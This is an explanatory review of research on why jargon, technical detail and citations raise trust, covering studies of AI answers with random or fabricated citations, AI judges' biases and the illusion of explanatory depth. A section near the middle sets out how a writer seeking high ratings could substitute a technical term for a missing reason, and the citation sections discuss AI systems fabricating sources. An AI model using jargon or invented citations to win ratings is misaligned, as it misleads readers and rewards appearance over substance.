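Detail doesn't have to be scientific to persuade. In mock trials in the late 1980s, the psychologists Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus found that jurors gave more weight to an eyewitness who recalled trivial details, even ones that had nothing to do with the culprit. The jurors probably reasoned that someone who remembered small things must have been paying attention and would remember the face too.

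Jurors who take trivial details as a sign of accurate memory may have it backwards. Psychology and Society's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* describes research from 1981 in which people who identified a culprit correctly had less accurate memories for peripheral details. Perhaps a witness who studies the face has less attention left for the surroundings. If accurate witnesses generally remember fewer such details, a juror should treat a wealth of them as a small reason for doubt. The persuasive effect is also uncertain. In four further studies in 1994, Bell and a colleague found that minor details did not significantly change how honest a witness seemed. However, judging honesty is different from judging memory, because a juror can think a witness is sincere but mistaken.

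The Jury Expert's *Looks like science must be true* (2015) describes experiments on advertisements for unproven supplements such as shark cartilage. People found the descriptions more convincing, and expected more benefit from the products, when the text included terms they couldn't understand, such as "angiogenesis inhibitor."

Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University, who wrote the article, had published a better-known study the year before. Participants read a paragraph about a medication, and some also saw a graph that repeated information from the text. Newswise's *Blinded by non science* reports that 96.6% of those who saw the graph believed the medication worked, compared with 67.7% of those who didn't. In another experiment, 57 people read the paragraph with or without the chemical formula of the active ingredient. FoodNavigator's *Blinded by science?* (2014) reports that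 those who saw the formula expected the drug to work for 5.9 hours, while the others expected 3.8 hours.

A graph can also persuade people legitimately, by helping them understand a number. Tal and Wansink tried to rule out this explanation by comparing the graph with an extra sentence that repeated the number, a 20% reduction in illness (LabOnline, *Sometimes a graph is just a graph*). They concluded that the graph persuaded people by looking scientific.

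*Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (Dragicevic and Jansen, 2017) tested the same question in four replications with 623 people in total. The text with a chart was no more persuasive than the text alone, and sometimes less. The chart did seem to improve understanding, though probably only slightly. FORRT's *Blinded with science* lists no other attempt to replicate the original study, and the result for the chemical formula still comes only from that study's 57 people.

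Wansink's other work has added to the doubts. In September 2018, Cornell found that he had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting data and using problematic statistical techniques. By then he had 13 retractions, according to BuzzFeed News' *Cornell Just Found Brian Wansink Guilty Of Scientific Misconduct*. Wansink admitted mistakes but denied fraud in a statement in Retraction Watch's *Wansink admits mistakes, but says there was “no fraud, no intentional misreporting”* (2018).

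The graph study had not been retracted as of March 2018, and Tal defended it in Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some Ironic Retractions* (2018). He said he had designed, run and analyzed the experiments himself, and another researcher had got the same results from reanalyzing one of the datasets. A reanalysis can catch calculation errors, but it can't show whether the original result was a fluke. The failed replications are therefore better evidence against the graph effect than Wansink's record is, and Tal's defense doesn't rebut them.

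### When complicated words lower ratings

Daniel Oppenheimer polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86.4% said they had used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. He tested whether this works in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006).

In the first experiment, 71 students each read part of a personal statement from an applicant to a graduate program in English. Oppenheimer made one version highly complex by replacing every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus, and another moderately complex by replacing every third one. The students decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence, which together gave a score from −7 to 7. The original averaged 0.67, the moderately complex version −0.17 and the highly complex version −2.1.

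Replacing words mechanically can make prose clumsy, so the students might have been reacting to misused words. Oppenheimer therefore compared two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes. On a seven-point scale, readers of the simpler translation rated the author more intelligent, both when they knew Descartes wrote the passage (6.5 against 5.6) and when they didn't (4.7 against 4.0). In a third experiment, Oppenheimer used the thesaurus to replace the long words in a sociology dissertation's abstract with shorter ones, and ratings of the author's intelligence rose from 4.26 to 4.80.

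Oppenheimer attributes these results to processing fluency, or how easily people read and take in a text. In a fourth experiment, a font that was hard to read lowered the author's rated intelligence from 4.50 to 4.04, though the words were the same. But when a printer low on toner made the text faint, readers rated the author higher, at 5.0 instead of 4.0. Oppenheimer suggests that they blamed the printer for the difficulty and then overcorrected. The toner experiment had only 27 students.

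The first four experiments all found effects in the same direction, but none is strong evidence alone. Usual two-sided tests on their figures give p-values of about .09 for the admissions essays (which the paper reports as below .05), .06 for Descartes, .05 for the dissertation and .10 for the font. The readers were also Stanford students who could probably understand the long words. Long words from a thesaurus are not quite jargon, because anyone can look them up, so they are weak evidence that the writer knows a subject. Oppenheimer notes that specialists might react differently, since they read their own jargon easily and might take its absence as a sign that the writer is an outsider.

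Research on popular science also finds plain language more persuasive. *The seduction of easiness* (Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues, 2012) found that laypeople agree more with a scientific claim, and rely more on their own evaluation of it, when the text is easy to understand. *When science becomes too easy* later showed this "easiness effect" for science that writers had simplified for the public.

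According to the British Psychological Society, Lisa Scharrer's team thinks technical language reminds readers how complex a topic is, while an easy account makes them feel they have mastered it. But when readers already have an opinion about a claim, easy text makes them rely more on their own judgment only if the claim agrees with that opinion. People who watched simple video summaries found the research more credible than people who watched technical ones, even after watching a video meant to correct this bias.

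Plain language can therefore mislead people too. A simple account of a weak study is no truer than a technical one, but readers may be more likely to agree with it and less inclined to ask an expert.

### Jargon in empty and complete explanations

Studies whose results favor jargon differ in several ways from those whose results favor plain words. The first group mostly added jargon to poor explanations and measured how satisfying or good people found the result. The second often replaced simple words with difficult ones in complete texts and measured comprehension, agreement or opinions of the author. Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, varied these features separately in nine preregistered experiments with 6,698 people.

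One of their questions was why scented candles cause bladder cancer. The circular explanation was that burning them changes how bladder cells replicate, which leads to cancer. The complete one was that the candles release chemicals that attach to our genetic material and damage it, so that cells multiply out of control. There was also a partial explanation, which mentioned physical, chemical and biological changes without describing them. The researchers then added jargon such as "base excision repair," or used it in place of ordinary words while keeping the length about the same. These are the changes in average ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with the plain version:

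| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon substituted | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Partial | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

The three changes between −0.10 and zero are not statistically significant. Jargon raised satisfaction only for circular explanations. It made most explanations harder to understand, and it made partial and complete ones less satisfying when it replaced plain words.

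Cruz and Lombrozo argue that laypeople notice when a circular explanation leaves something out, and assume that the technical term fills the gap. Participants reported fewer gaps in circular explanations that contained jargon, and those reports statistically accounted for over half of the increase in satisfaction with these explanations. This is suggestive, but people rated gaps and satisfaction on the same page, and both ratings could reflect a general liking for the explanation.

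The jargon also carried some information. Base excision repair is one way cells fix damaged DNA, so a reader who knew this could see how disrupting it might cause cancer. To rule out such knowledge, the researchers invented terms that could teach readers nothing, such as "dryholysis" in place of "hydrolysis." This purely false signal still made circular explanations more satisfying, by about 0.4 points, compared with 0.8 for real terms in a similar experiment. The gain was about 0.3 when the explanations appeared as social media posts and each person saw only one version.

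These results again support the claim from the first neuroscience experiments that bad explanations benefit most, which later work had failed to confirm. Hopkins and colleagues' data partly support it. Among their online workers, reductive information raised ratings of bad explanations by 0.47 points and good ones by 0.09, but the students showed no such difference. Perhaps the good explanations in the neuroscience studies left gaps that Cruz and Lombrozo's complete ones did not. But gaps can't be the whole answer, because the partial explanations also had them and gained nothing from jargon. Cruz and Lombrozo used only three to five topics in each of these experiments, so the pattern may not hold for scientific explanations in general.

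### Why does technical detail persuade?

Length explains some of the results. Weisberg and colleagues found that extra words raise ratings by themselves, and in the candle experiments jargon helped circular explanations more when it made them longer. But jargon still helped when the length stayed the same, and longer text didn't make complete explanations more satisfying. An extra sentence also didn't impress the readers with science degrees in Eriksson's study.

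A preference for reduction, or explanation in more basic terms, fits the neuroscience studies and most of the pattern that Hopkins and colleagues found. It doesn't fit their social science result, and the later replications count against it. Details can also persuade without being reductive. An equation about sequential effects doesn't explain food sharing in more basic terms, and a witness's memory for trivial details doesn't reduce anything either. Reduction is therefore at most one of the things that make a detail seem relevant.

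The idea that readers take technical detail as a sign of expertise explains more cases. It explains why an equation impresses people who can't read it, and why people with the relevant training are less easily impressed. It may also explain why Oppenheimer's long words failed, since they don't belong to any field and most of the student readers had used the same trick. But when Cruz and Lombrozo asked people to rate the source's expertise, jargon raised the ratings for both complete and circular explanations. If inferred expertise were enough, jargon should have made both kinds more satisfying, but it did so only for the circular ones.

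Ease of reading makes text more persuasive, which works against jargon. This accounts for the easiness effect and for the lower ratings when jargon replaces plain words in a good explanation. It can't account for why substituting jargon in circular explanations raised satisfaction by 0.40 points while lowering comprehensibility by 0.48.

None of these four explanations covers all the evidence. A combination fits better: jargon suggests that the writer knows something, but it also makes the text harder to read. If a text's explanation has an obvious gap, readers can assume the jargon fills it, and this benefit may outweigh the added difficulty. A complete explanation has no such gap, so jargon only makes it harder to read.

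### What a writer who wants high ratings would do

Jargon is most likely to raise ratings when readers lack the training to assess it, the answer has little substance, and readers are rating how satisfying the answer seems. It works best when added to text that readers can still follow. Plain words work better when the answer is already complete, or when readers rate how well they understood it. They may also work better when readers judge whether a claim is true or how intelligent its author is.

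A writer who cares only about ratings should therefore explain things plainly whenever there is a real explanation. In the candle experiments, complete explanations scored more than 1.5 points higher than circular ones, while adding jargon to circular explanations raised their scores by only 0.68 points. If such a writer had no explanation, they would get higher ratings by keeping the sentences simple and using a technical term in place of the missing reason.

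If many writers followed that advice, jargon would become more common in bad answers than in good ones, so readers would have reason to doubt an answer that used it.

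## Do citations raise trust even when they are irrelevant or invented?

Citations should be harder to abuse than jargon, because any reader can look them up. But AI systems produce both fabricated citations, which refer to works that don't exist, and unsupported citations, which refer to real works that don't back the claims they are attached to.

In experiments with the general public, citations raised trust in AI answers slightly, and people showed little sign of noticing bad ones. But the evidence that irrelevant or invented citations raise trust as much as good ones is weaker than the papers' summaries suggest. Researchers who vote on answers about scientific literature seem to mark down answers with bad citations, and in one experiment links to sources helped people reject wrong answers.

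### Random citations under a chatbot's answers

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) built a website where 303 people recruited online each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own. ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. The citations appeared as numbers in brackets, and hovering over a number showed a web address.

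Some people got "valid" citations, which were the top Google results for the text of the answer, though these didn't necessarily support it. Others got random citations, which the researchers took from other participants' questions.

| Citations | Average trust | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | 1,064 |
| One | 8.10 | 959 |
| Five | 8.17 | 1,017 |

One citation raised trust by 0.37 points, or about 0.16 standard deviations. Five citations raised it no more than one did, contrary to what Ding and colleagues had predicted. These averages mix valid and random citations, so the researchers also ran a regression that separated the two and adjusted for age, education and other characteristics. They estimated that having citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but that trust was 0.27 points lower when the citations were random than when they were valid.

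That loss is hard to explain because participants rarely checked the citations. They hovered over one in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%. In the other 90%, a random citation looked the same as a valid one. If the whole loss came from the answers people checked, each of those would have had to lose nearly three points. But the checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, less than a point below cited answers in general. Checking a random citation also didn't lower people's trust in later answers.

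The regression treated ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten different people, which makes chance differences between groups look more reliable than they are. Part of the gap between random and valid citations may therefore be a chance difference between the 87 people who saw random citations and the 110 who saw valid ones.

Ding and colleagues also claim in their abstract that citations raised trust even when they were random, but no test in the paper shows this. Taken at face value, the two regression results put random citations about 0.13 points above no citations (0.39 minus 0.27). The researchers don't test that difference, and it is smaller than the margin of error their standard errors imply. Their only direct comparison covers random citations that people had checked. Those answers scored 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was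 not significant (p = .38). The comparison also rests on fewer than 193 answers, since that total includes checked valid citations.

A random citation probably adds little or no trust once a reader checks it. The better argument that irrelevant citations raise trust is that hardly anyone checks them. If a bracketed number raises trust and readers don't look up the source, a random citation should work as well as a valid one.

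People were also more likely to check answers they trusted less. Ding and colleagues see this as support for the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. Doubt may lead people to check, but what they find may also make them doubt, and the data can't separate the two. People who saw five citations didn't trust the answers more than people who saw one, but they were more likely to check. During the experiment, 59 of the 101 people who saw five citations checked at least one, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one.

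### The same text with and without references

Everyone in Ding and colleagues' study asked different questions and so got different answers, but Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, kept the text the same. They collected the AI-written answers that Google gave to nine searches, including "how often do adults need vaccines" and one about whether more gun control leads to more or less crime. They showed several versions of these answers to 4,927 American adults. One group of 814 people saw the answers without references, and another 785 saw them with clickable references.

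Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers combined these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. Participants also rated, on the same scale, how willing they were to share the answer with a friend. References raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share by 0.12, both less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Highlighting the parts of an answer that the AI was sure or unsure about lowered trust by 0.16 points.

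The main analysis reports both gains as highly significant (p < .001), but it doesn't account for each person having given nine ratings. In a stricter check, Li and Aral reshuffled people among the groups to see how often chance would produce gains this large. This gave p-values of .03 for trust and .04 for sharing, so the gains are probably real but less certain than the main analysis suggests.

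References had a larger effect on people without a college degree, people who worked outside the technology industry, and Democrats. The paper's conclusion adds people with less experience of generative AI, but its results show no significant difference by how often people used it. The differences by education and industry fit the theory that people rely more on cues when they are less able to judge the content, but the difference between the parties has no such obvious explanation.

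Li and Aral also tested whether the quality of the references mattered. They made versions of seven of the nine answers with bad references, and each person in the reference group saw three of these. These versions scored 0.02 points lower on trust and 0.01 lower on sharing, but neither difference was significant. Li and Aral conclude that references induce trust even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken."

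The test was milder than that conclusion suggests. The researchers altered only one reference in each bad version. In five answers it became a broken link, and in the other two it became a working link to an irrelevant page. Someone who finds one dead link can still reasonably give the answer credit for its other references.

The result for broken links is precise enough to make a loss of more than about 0.05 points unlikely. The result for irrelevant links has a margin of error of about 0.13 points, which is larger than the benefit of having references, so the experiment can't show whether a single irrelevant link would cancel that benefit.

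Google accidentally supplied another example when its answer about fighting inflation recommended higher government spending and lower taxes, which are ways to fight *deflation*, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation." Li and Aral left this answer out of their test of bad references because it had no valid version. But everyone in the reference group saw it, and inflation was one of only three topics, out of nine, on which references significantly raised trust. This is a single topic, so chance may have played a part. Still, a citation that didn't support the answer appears to have raised trust in it, even though the answer was wrong.

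People paid some attention to the references. They spent about six seconds longer on each answer that had references, and most of the extra time went to the first few answers. But people whose first answer contained a bad reference trusted that answer no less than other people trusted their first answer.

### What public votes show

In both experiments, people rated one answer at a time. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead studied choices between two answers, as in preference data. Visitors to the study's website asked a question, received answers from two unnamed AI models that could search the web, and voted for the better one. The site collected about 12,000 votes from people in 136 countries between March and May 2025.

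To find which features were associated with winning, the researchers added terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for the differences between the two answers. A positive coefficient means that answers with more of a feature tended to win. The coefficient was 0.209 for the number of citations and 0.334 for length.

They then sorted the citations by whether the linked page supported the claim. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, the one that led by one unit of citations on the paper's normalized scale would have a 57.1% chance of winning if its extra citations were supporting, and 56.8% if they were irrelevant. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with votes.

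This analysis is correlational, as Miroyan and colleagues stress, so it doesn't prove that irrelevant citations win votes. The researchers did not add irrelevant citations to an answer to see whether it did better. An answer that covers more of a topic makes more claims and has room for more citations of every kind, so users may have voted for the coverage. The researchers acknowledge that the number of citations may correlate with coverage and accuracy.

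The labeling of citations is another weak point. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, labeled them in only 780 conversations, and human experts checked some of the results. The researchers found that some citations labeled irrelevant led to loosely related pages, and that in other cases the answer's claim differed only subtly from the source, so a user who gave such an answer a little credit for its sources wasn't entirely wrong.

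The votes show that the public didn't reliably separate good citations from bad ones, but people didn't simply reward whatever looked most authoritative. Answers that cited technology sites, blogs and social media tended to win, while those that cited Wikipedia tended to lose. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question, or out of date for questions about recent events. The number of citations mattered most when people asked for analysis, and made no significant difference when they wanted practical guidance, such as help with debugging.

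### When researchers are the judges

In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar site for questions about scientific literature and collected over 20,000 votes. The first voters were 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. For each question, two models received the same excerpts from relevant papers and wrote answers with citations. The site stripped out bold text and bullet points so that formatting wouldn't sway the vote.

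The researchers' votes looked quite different from the public's:

| Feature of the answer | Coefficient, public | Coefficient, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |

Researchers favored answers with supporting citations about as strongly as they voted against answers with bad ones. The number of citations hardly mattered. These figures are also correlational, and a language model again did the labeling, this time for 3,000 votes.

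Zhao and colleagues counted irrelevant and contradicting citations together, so the last row isn't a like-for-like comparison. If the contradicting ones account for most of the penalty, researchers may be more tolerant of irrelevant citations than the table suggests. Answers may also have lost votes because their claims were wrong, rather than because of the citations themselves. Specialists can often see that a claim is wrong without opening the source, and wrong claims probably come with bad citations more often than right ones do.

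Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analyzed 12,249 of the same votes in more detail. They estimated the influence of several features together, including length and how much each answer said that the other didn't. They also separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites eight papers once each has a diversity of 3. If it cites each of them twice, it has 16 citations but its diversity is still 3. If all its citations go to one paper, its diversity is 0.

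Researchers preferred answers with fewer but more diverse citations. An increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. The diversity estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 3.5 points.

The preference for fewer citations seems to conflict with the small positive coefficient that Zhao and colleagues found in data from the same site. The likely reason is that Hou and colleagues compared answers with equally diverse citations. Among such answers, the one with more citations mostly repeats sources. Researchers may dislike this repetition without objecting to an additional paper.

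Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in ResearchQA, a dataset with 169 usable comparisons by annotators with PhD-level training. Diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 11.7 points, and the number of citations lowered it by 6.5. They could also use this dataset to study mismatched citations, which are numbers in the text with no entry in the reference list or entries in the list that are never cited in the text. An increase of one standard deviation in mismatched citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points.

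Anyone can spot a mismatch by comparing the text with the list. The penalty shows that careful readers mark down visible mistakes, but they might still miss a fabricated citation with a complete and plausible entry. The annotators in both datasets could open the cited sources, but the analysis doesn't show how often they did.

### Four AI judges on the same answers

Hou and colleagues also gave the comparisons to four AI judges. Three were general-purpose models, and the fourth, Skywork-Critic, was built to judge answers. The prompt listed relevance, accuracy, clarity and "appropriate use of citations" as criteria, but the judges could not read the sources. The table shows the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, for a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature. The last column comes from ResearchQA and the others from the larger dataset. Results in parentheses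 are not statistically significant.

| Judge | Citation diversity | Number of citations | Length | Mismatched citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | (−1.2) | −10.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | (+0.1) |
| Gemma 3 | +5.2 | (+1.4) | +11.1 | (−2.3) |
| Qwen3 | +6.2 | (−0.4) | +9.4 | (+0.4) |
| Skywork-Critic | +7.0 | −12.8 | (0.0) | (+1.2) |

In the larger dataset, all four AI judges gave citation diversity about three to four times as much weight as the researchers did. Citing many different papers may well be a sign of a good answer, but the AI judges couldn't tell whether those papers supported the answer. None significantly penalized mismatched citations, though they could have detected these from the text alone.

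The judges also differed a lot. The three general-purpose models favored longer answers, while Skywork-Critic showed no preference on length but strongly penalized answers with many citations. A developer who replaces human voters with an AI judge therefore gets different biases depending on the model. Changing the prompt made less difference. The judges made the same choice at least 84% of the time when Hou and colleagues asked them to reason step by step or told them to ignore length.

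To test whether the accuracy of references affected the AI judges' choices, the researchers damaged the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair. They changed the years to future ones, changed them to wrong past ones, or scrambled the words in the titles. Each change made all four judges less likely to choose the damaged answer, by 6 to 20 percentage points.

A fourth change swapped the web addresses around, so the titles looked normal but the links led to the wrong papers. This lowered an answer's score by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two of the judges. Every judge also took off more points for wrong past years than for future years, though a future year is the more obvious mistake. The AI judges clearly react when a reference list looks different, but it isn't clear that they assess whether the references are correct.

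### When sources help people catch mistakes

A person risks little by trusting an answer or voting for it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured reliance as well as ratings in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. The participants looked for sources to verify ChatGPT's answers, and were less likely to accept a wrong answer when the sources contained helpful information.

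In the main experiment, 308 people saw difficult factual questions with responses attributed to a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared the responses with real AI tools so they could control what each one contained. Each response was either right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without clickable sources. Every participant saw responses of all these kinds.

| Added to the response | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
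|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Rose | Rose |
| Sources | Rose, but by less | Fell |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. Sources helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when they contradicted themselves, which readers could notice without outside knowledge.

Ratings alone would not have shown this contrast between explanations and sources. Adding an explanation, sources or both made people more confident in their own final answers and less inclined to ask a follow-up question, and it raised their ratings of the AI's justification.

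This encouraging result comes from a favorable case. The participants were trying to answer a specific question correctly, which gave them a reason to open the links. AI tools had actually produced the sources, and the researchers noticed flaws in some of them, but they didn't compare good sources with irrelevant or invented ones. The experiment shows that sources of ordinary quality can protect people from wrong answers, but it doesn't show what effect bad sources would have.

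### Why do the results disagree?

Expertise is the most obvious explanation for the difference between public voters and researchers. Li and Aral's finding about education fits that explanation, though a college degree is a poor measure of whether someone knows about, say, police oversight. But none of these studies showed the same answers to experts and laypeople. The two voting sites also differed in their questions, in their models and in how they labeled citations, any of which could have contributed to the gap.

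Random noise in the public's votes is a less likely explanation, because careless votes would pull all the coefficients toward zero rather than give irrelevant citations a clearly positive one.

Access to the sources can't explain much by itself, because Li and Aral's participants could click on the references too. Whether people use that access may matter more. Kim and colleagues' participants had a question to get right, while someone rating an answer has little reason to spend several minutes reading the sources. None of the studies tested this by randomly giving some people working links and others the same references as plain text, or by paying some participants for accuracy and others just for finishing.

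The difference between trust and reliance has the best support, because Kim and colleagues measured both in one experiment. Sources improved people's ratings of the AI's responses and made people less likely to accept the wrong ones. So the citations in the experiments by Ding and colleagues and by Li and Aral could have raised trust without making people more likely to act on false information. However, this has been shown only for sources of ordinary quality. An irrelevant source might lead people who open it to reject a wrong answer, but reassure people who don't.

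The studies also used different kinds of bad citations. Ding and colleagues' random citations led to real pages about other people's questions. Li and Aral spoiled one reference per answer, usually by breaking the link. The mismatches that researchers marked down were visible on the page. None of these studies showed people an answer in which every reference was invented, so they provide less evidence about fabricated citations than about irrelevant ones. Based on the other results, a fabricated citation with a plausible title and no link should raise trust about as much as a real one until somebody tries to look it up, because a casual reader would see nothing wrong with it. These experiments didn't test that prediction.

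## Why do people believe they have understood an explanation when they have not?

Few people open the sources under an answer, perhaps partly because they think they already understand the answer. They are often wrong. In the illusion of explanatory depth, people believe they understand how something works in more detail than they can explain. Psychologists have repeatedly found the illusion with household devices, though they disagree about its causes and about how much of it comes from the way they ask the questions. Explanations from AI can also lead people to accept wrong answers, but it isn't clear how much a false sense of understanding contributes.

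### How to expose the illusion

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University named the illusion in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure, which goes like this for someone whose items include a zipper:

1. The participant learns a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and uses it to rate how well they understand 48 things.
2. They write out how the zipper works, step by step, saying how each step causes the next. They do the same for three other items.
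3. They rate their understanding again.
4. They answer a question that requires knowing the mechanism, such as why a closed zipper doesn't open when someone pulls the two sides apart.
5. They read an expert's account of the mechanism.
6. They rate their understanding once more.

Most people can write that pulling a zipper's slider up joins the two rows of teeth and pulling it down separates them. This accurately describes what a zipper does but doesn't explain how. The slider bends the two rows as they enter it, which widens the gaps between neighboring teeth so that each tooth can slip between two on the other side. When the rows straighten, the teeth lock. On the way down, a wedge inside the slider forces them apart. Someone who rated their understanding a 5 may find they can write nothing beyond "joins the teeth."

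People rate their understanding of a device lower after they try to explain how it works. The size of the drop depends on the device, as Wilson reports in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*. In an earlier study from the same laboratory, 51 people explained five devices. Their ratings fell by 0.37 standard deviations for a can opener, 0.65 for piano keys, 0.67 for a zipper and 0.83 for a car's ignition system, but did not fall significantly for the fifth device. In Wilson's first experiment, 69 students each explained six devices. The averages imply that their ratings for those devices fell from about 4.1 to about 3.6 on a seven-point scale.

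Rozenblit and Keil found little or no drop in ratings when they asked about facts, such as the names of capital cities, or about movie plots and procedures like cooking pasta, so people aren't just overconfident about everything they know. This may be because facts are easy to test in one's head. Before giving a rating, people can try to name the capital of Peru and see whether they can, but they can't check their understanding of how a zipper works as quickly.

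### What people know about bicycles

A drop in ratings shows that people changed their minds about how much they knew, but it doesn't directly measure what they knew. In 2006, a psychologist at the University of Liverpool tested what people knew about bicycles. Participants drew the pedals, the chain and the missing part of the frame on an incomplete sketch of a bicycle. For each part, they then chose which of four pictures showed the correct position, in case they knew the answer but couldn't draw it.

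The study counted only mistakes that would seriously impair the bicycle. The most common was a chain around both wheels, which would have to stretch whenever the rider turned. Other people joined the two wheels with a bar, so the rider couldn't steer.

| Participants | Number | Made an error in the drawing | Chose a wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 40% |
| Non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60% | 55% |
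| Non-experts with a real bicycle in view | 58 | 16% | 12% |
| Cycling experts | 68 | 9% | 13% |

Most of the non-experts rarely or never cycled, but nearly all of them had learned to. Telling people to think about the function of each part didn't help. (The error rate rose in that group mainly because it included a larger share of women, who made about three times as many errors as men in the first two groups.)

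The first group rated their knowledge of how bicycles work, on a scale from 1 to 7, at an average of 4.6 before the task and 4.5 after it. The second group's average went from 4.2 to 4.0. Neither change was statistically significant, so drawing a bicycle that couldn't be ridden did little to lower most people's opinion of their knowledge when nobody had told them about their mistakes.

These people rated themselves near the middle of the scale, though, so they weren't wildly overconfident. Those who gave themselves higher ratings made somewhat fewer errors, so the ratings partly reflected what people knew, but people couldn't tell from their own ratings whether they could say where the chain goes.

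### Where the feeling of understanding comes from

Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people mistake seeing a mechanism for understanding it. The Liverpool study fits that idea, since most people got everything right when they had a real bicycle in view. They may normally feel that they know how a bicycle works because they can look at one whenever they need to. A written explanation might mislead readers in a similar way. Each step seems obvious while it is on the screen, so readers may assume they could reproduce the steps from memory.

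Visible parts can't be the whole cause, however. Rozenblit and Keil expected people to overestimate their knowledge more for mechanical objects with visible parts than for electrical devices with hidden ones. The figures from Wilson's laboratory suggest the opposite, since the drop for the ignition system was more than twice the drop for the can opener. Five devices are too few to be sure, but people also overestimate how well they understand tides and earthquakes, whose mechanisms they have never seen.

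Another proposed cause is that people treat a name as an explanation. The Dish's *Do You Understand Zippers?* (2012) quotes the psychologist Art Markman, who argues that buzzwords act as placeholders for concepts people don't fully understand. For example, someone can say that a phone connects to a speaker "by Bluetooth" without knowing what Bluetooth does. Adults may accept a name as an explanation because they value mechanisms less. In four studies about elementary school science, adults, including schoolteachers, gave mechanisms lower priority than labels and functions.

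Markman's point is an observation about everyday speech rather than an experimental result. Its best support comes from the scented-candle experiments, in which Cruz and Lombrozo found that even invented technical terms made circular explanations more satisfying. But those participants were judging someone else's explanation, and may not have thought they understood the mechanism any better.

People also rarely have to explain how things work, so they rarely find out that they can't. This helps explain the contrast with procedures. Someone who wrongly believes they can cook pasta will find out when they try, but they can use a zipper every day without discovering that they don't understand how it works.

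The cause most relevant to AI is that people treat other people's knowledge as their own. Nearly everyone would say they know that humans need oxygen, though few can say why. Wilson describes a 2016 study in which Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told people about invented natural phenomena. People rated their own understanding higher when they heard that scientists understood the phenomenon and that the explanation was easily accessible, even though they had learned nothing about how it worked. Later research on economics suggests that experts' knowledge can also make laypeople feel that they understand more, and that they then see less need for an expert.

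This is strong evidence that borrowed knowledge can raise people's ratings of their own understanding, because nobody could have seen the mechanism of a phenomenon that doesn't exist. It is weaker evidence about why people overrate their understanding of zippers. People judge fairly well whether they know the capital of Peru, even though others know it too and are just as easy to ask. Borrowed knowledge probably misleads people most when they have no quick way to test what they know.

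*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that search engines and AI will make people more likely to overestimate their understanding, because people feel they know whatever they can easily get from an outside source. It adds that they may also overestimate the source's knowledge or mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists' sense of understanding can also be misleading, despite their training, and that philosophers of science should take this possibility seriously.

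### Does explaining reveal ignorance or change the question?

The basic finding has held up well. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion of explanatory depth for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people. They expected a sense of power to strengthen the illusion, but power had only a small effect.

Wilson considers whether the drop could be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones. A person who gives a 7 partly by mistake will probably give a lower rating next time, but a person who gives a 1 partly by mistake will probably give a higher one, so the group's average shouldn't move. A spurious drop could appear if researchers had people explain only the devices they had rated highly. Wilson fixed the lists of devices in advance and swapped them between two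 groups of students, so regression to the mean is an unlikely cause.

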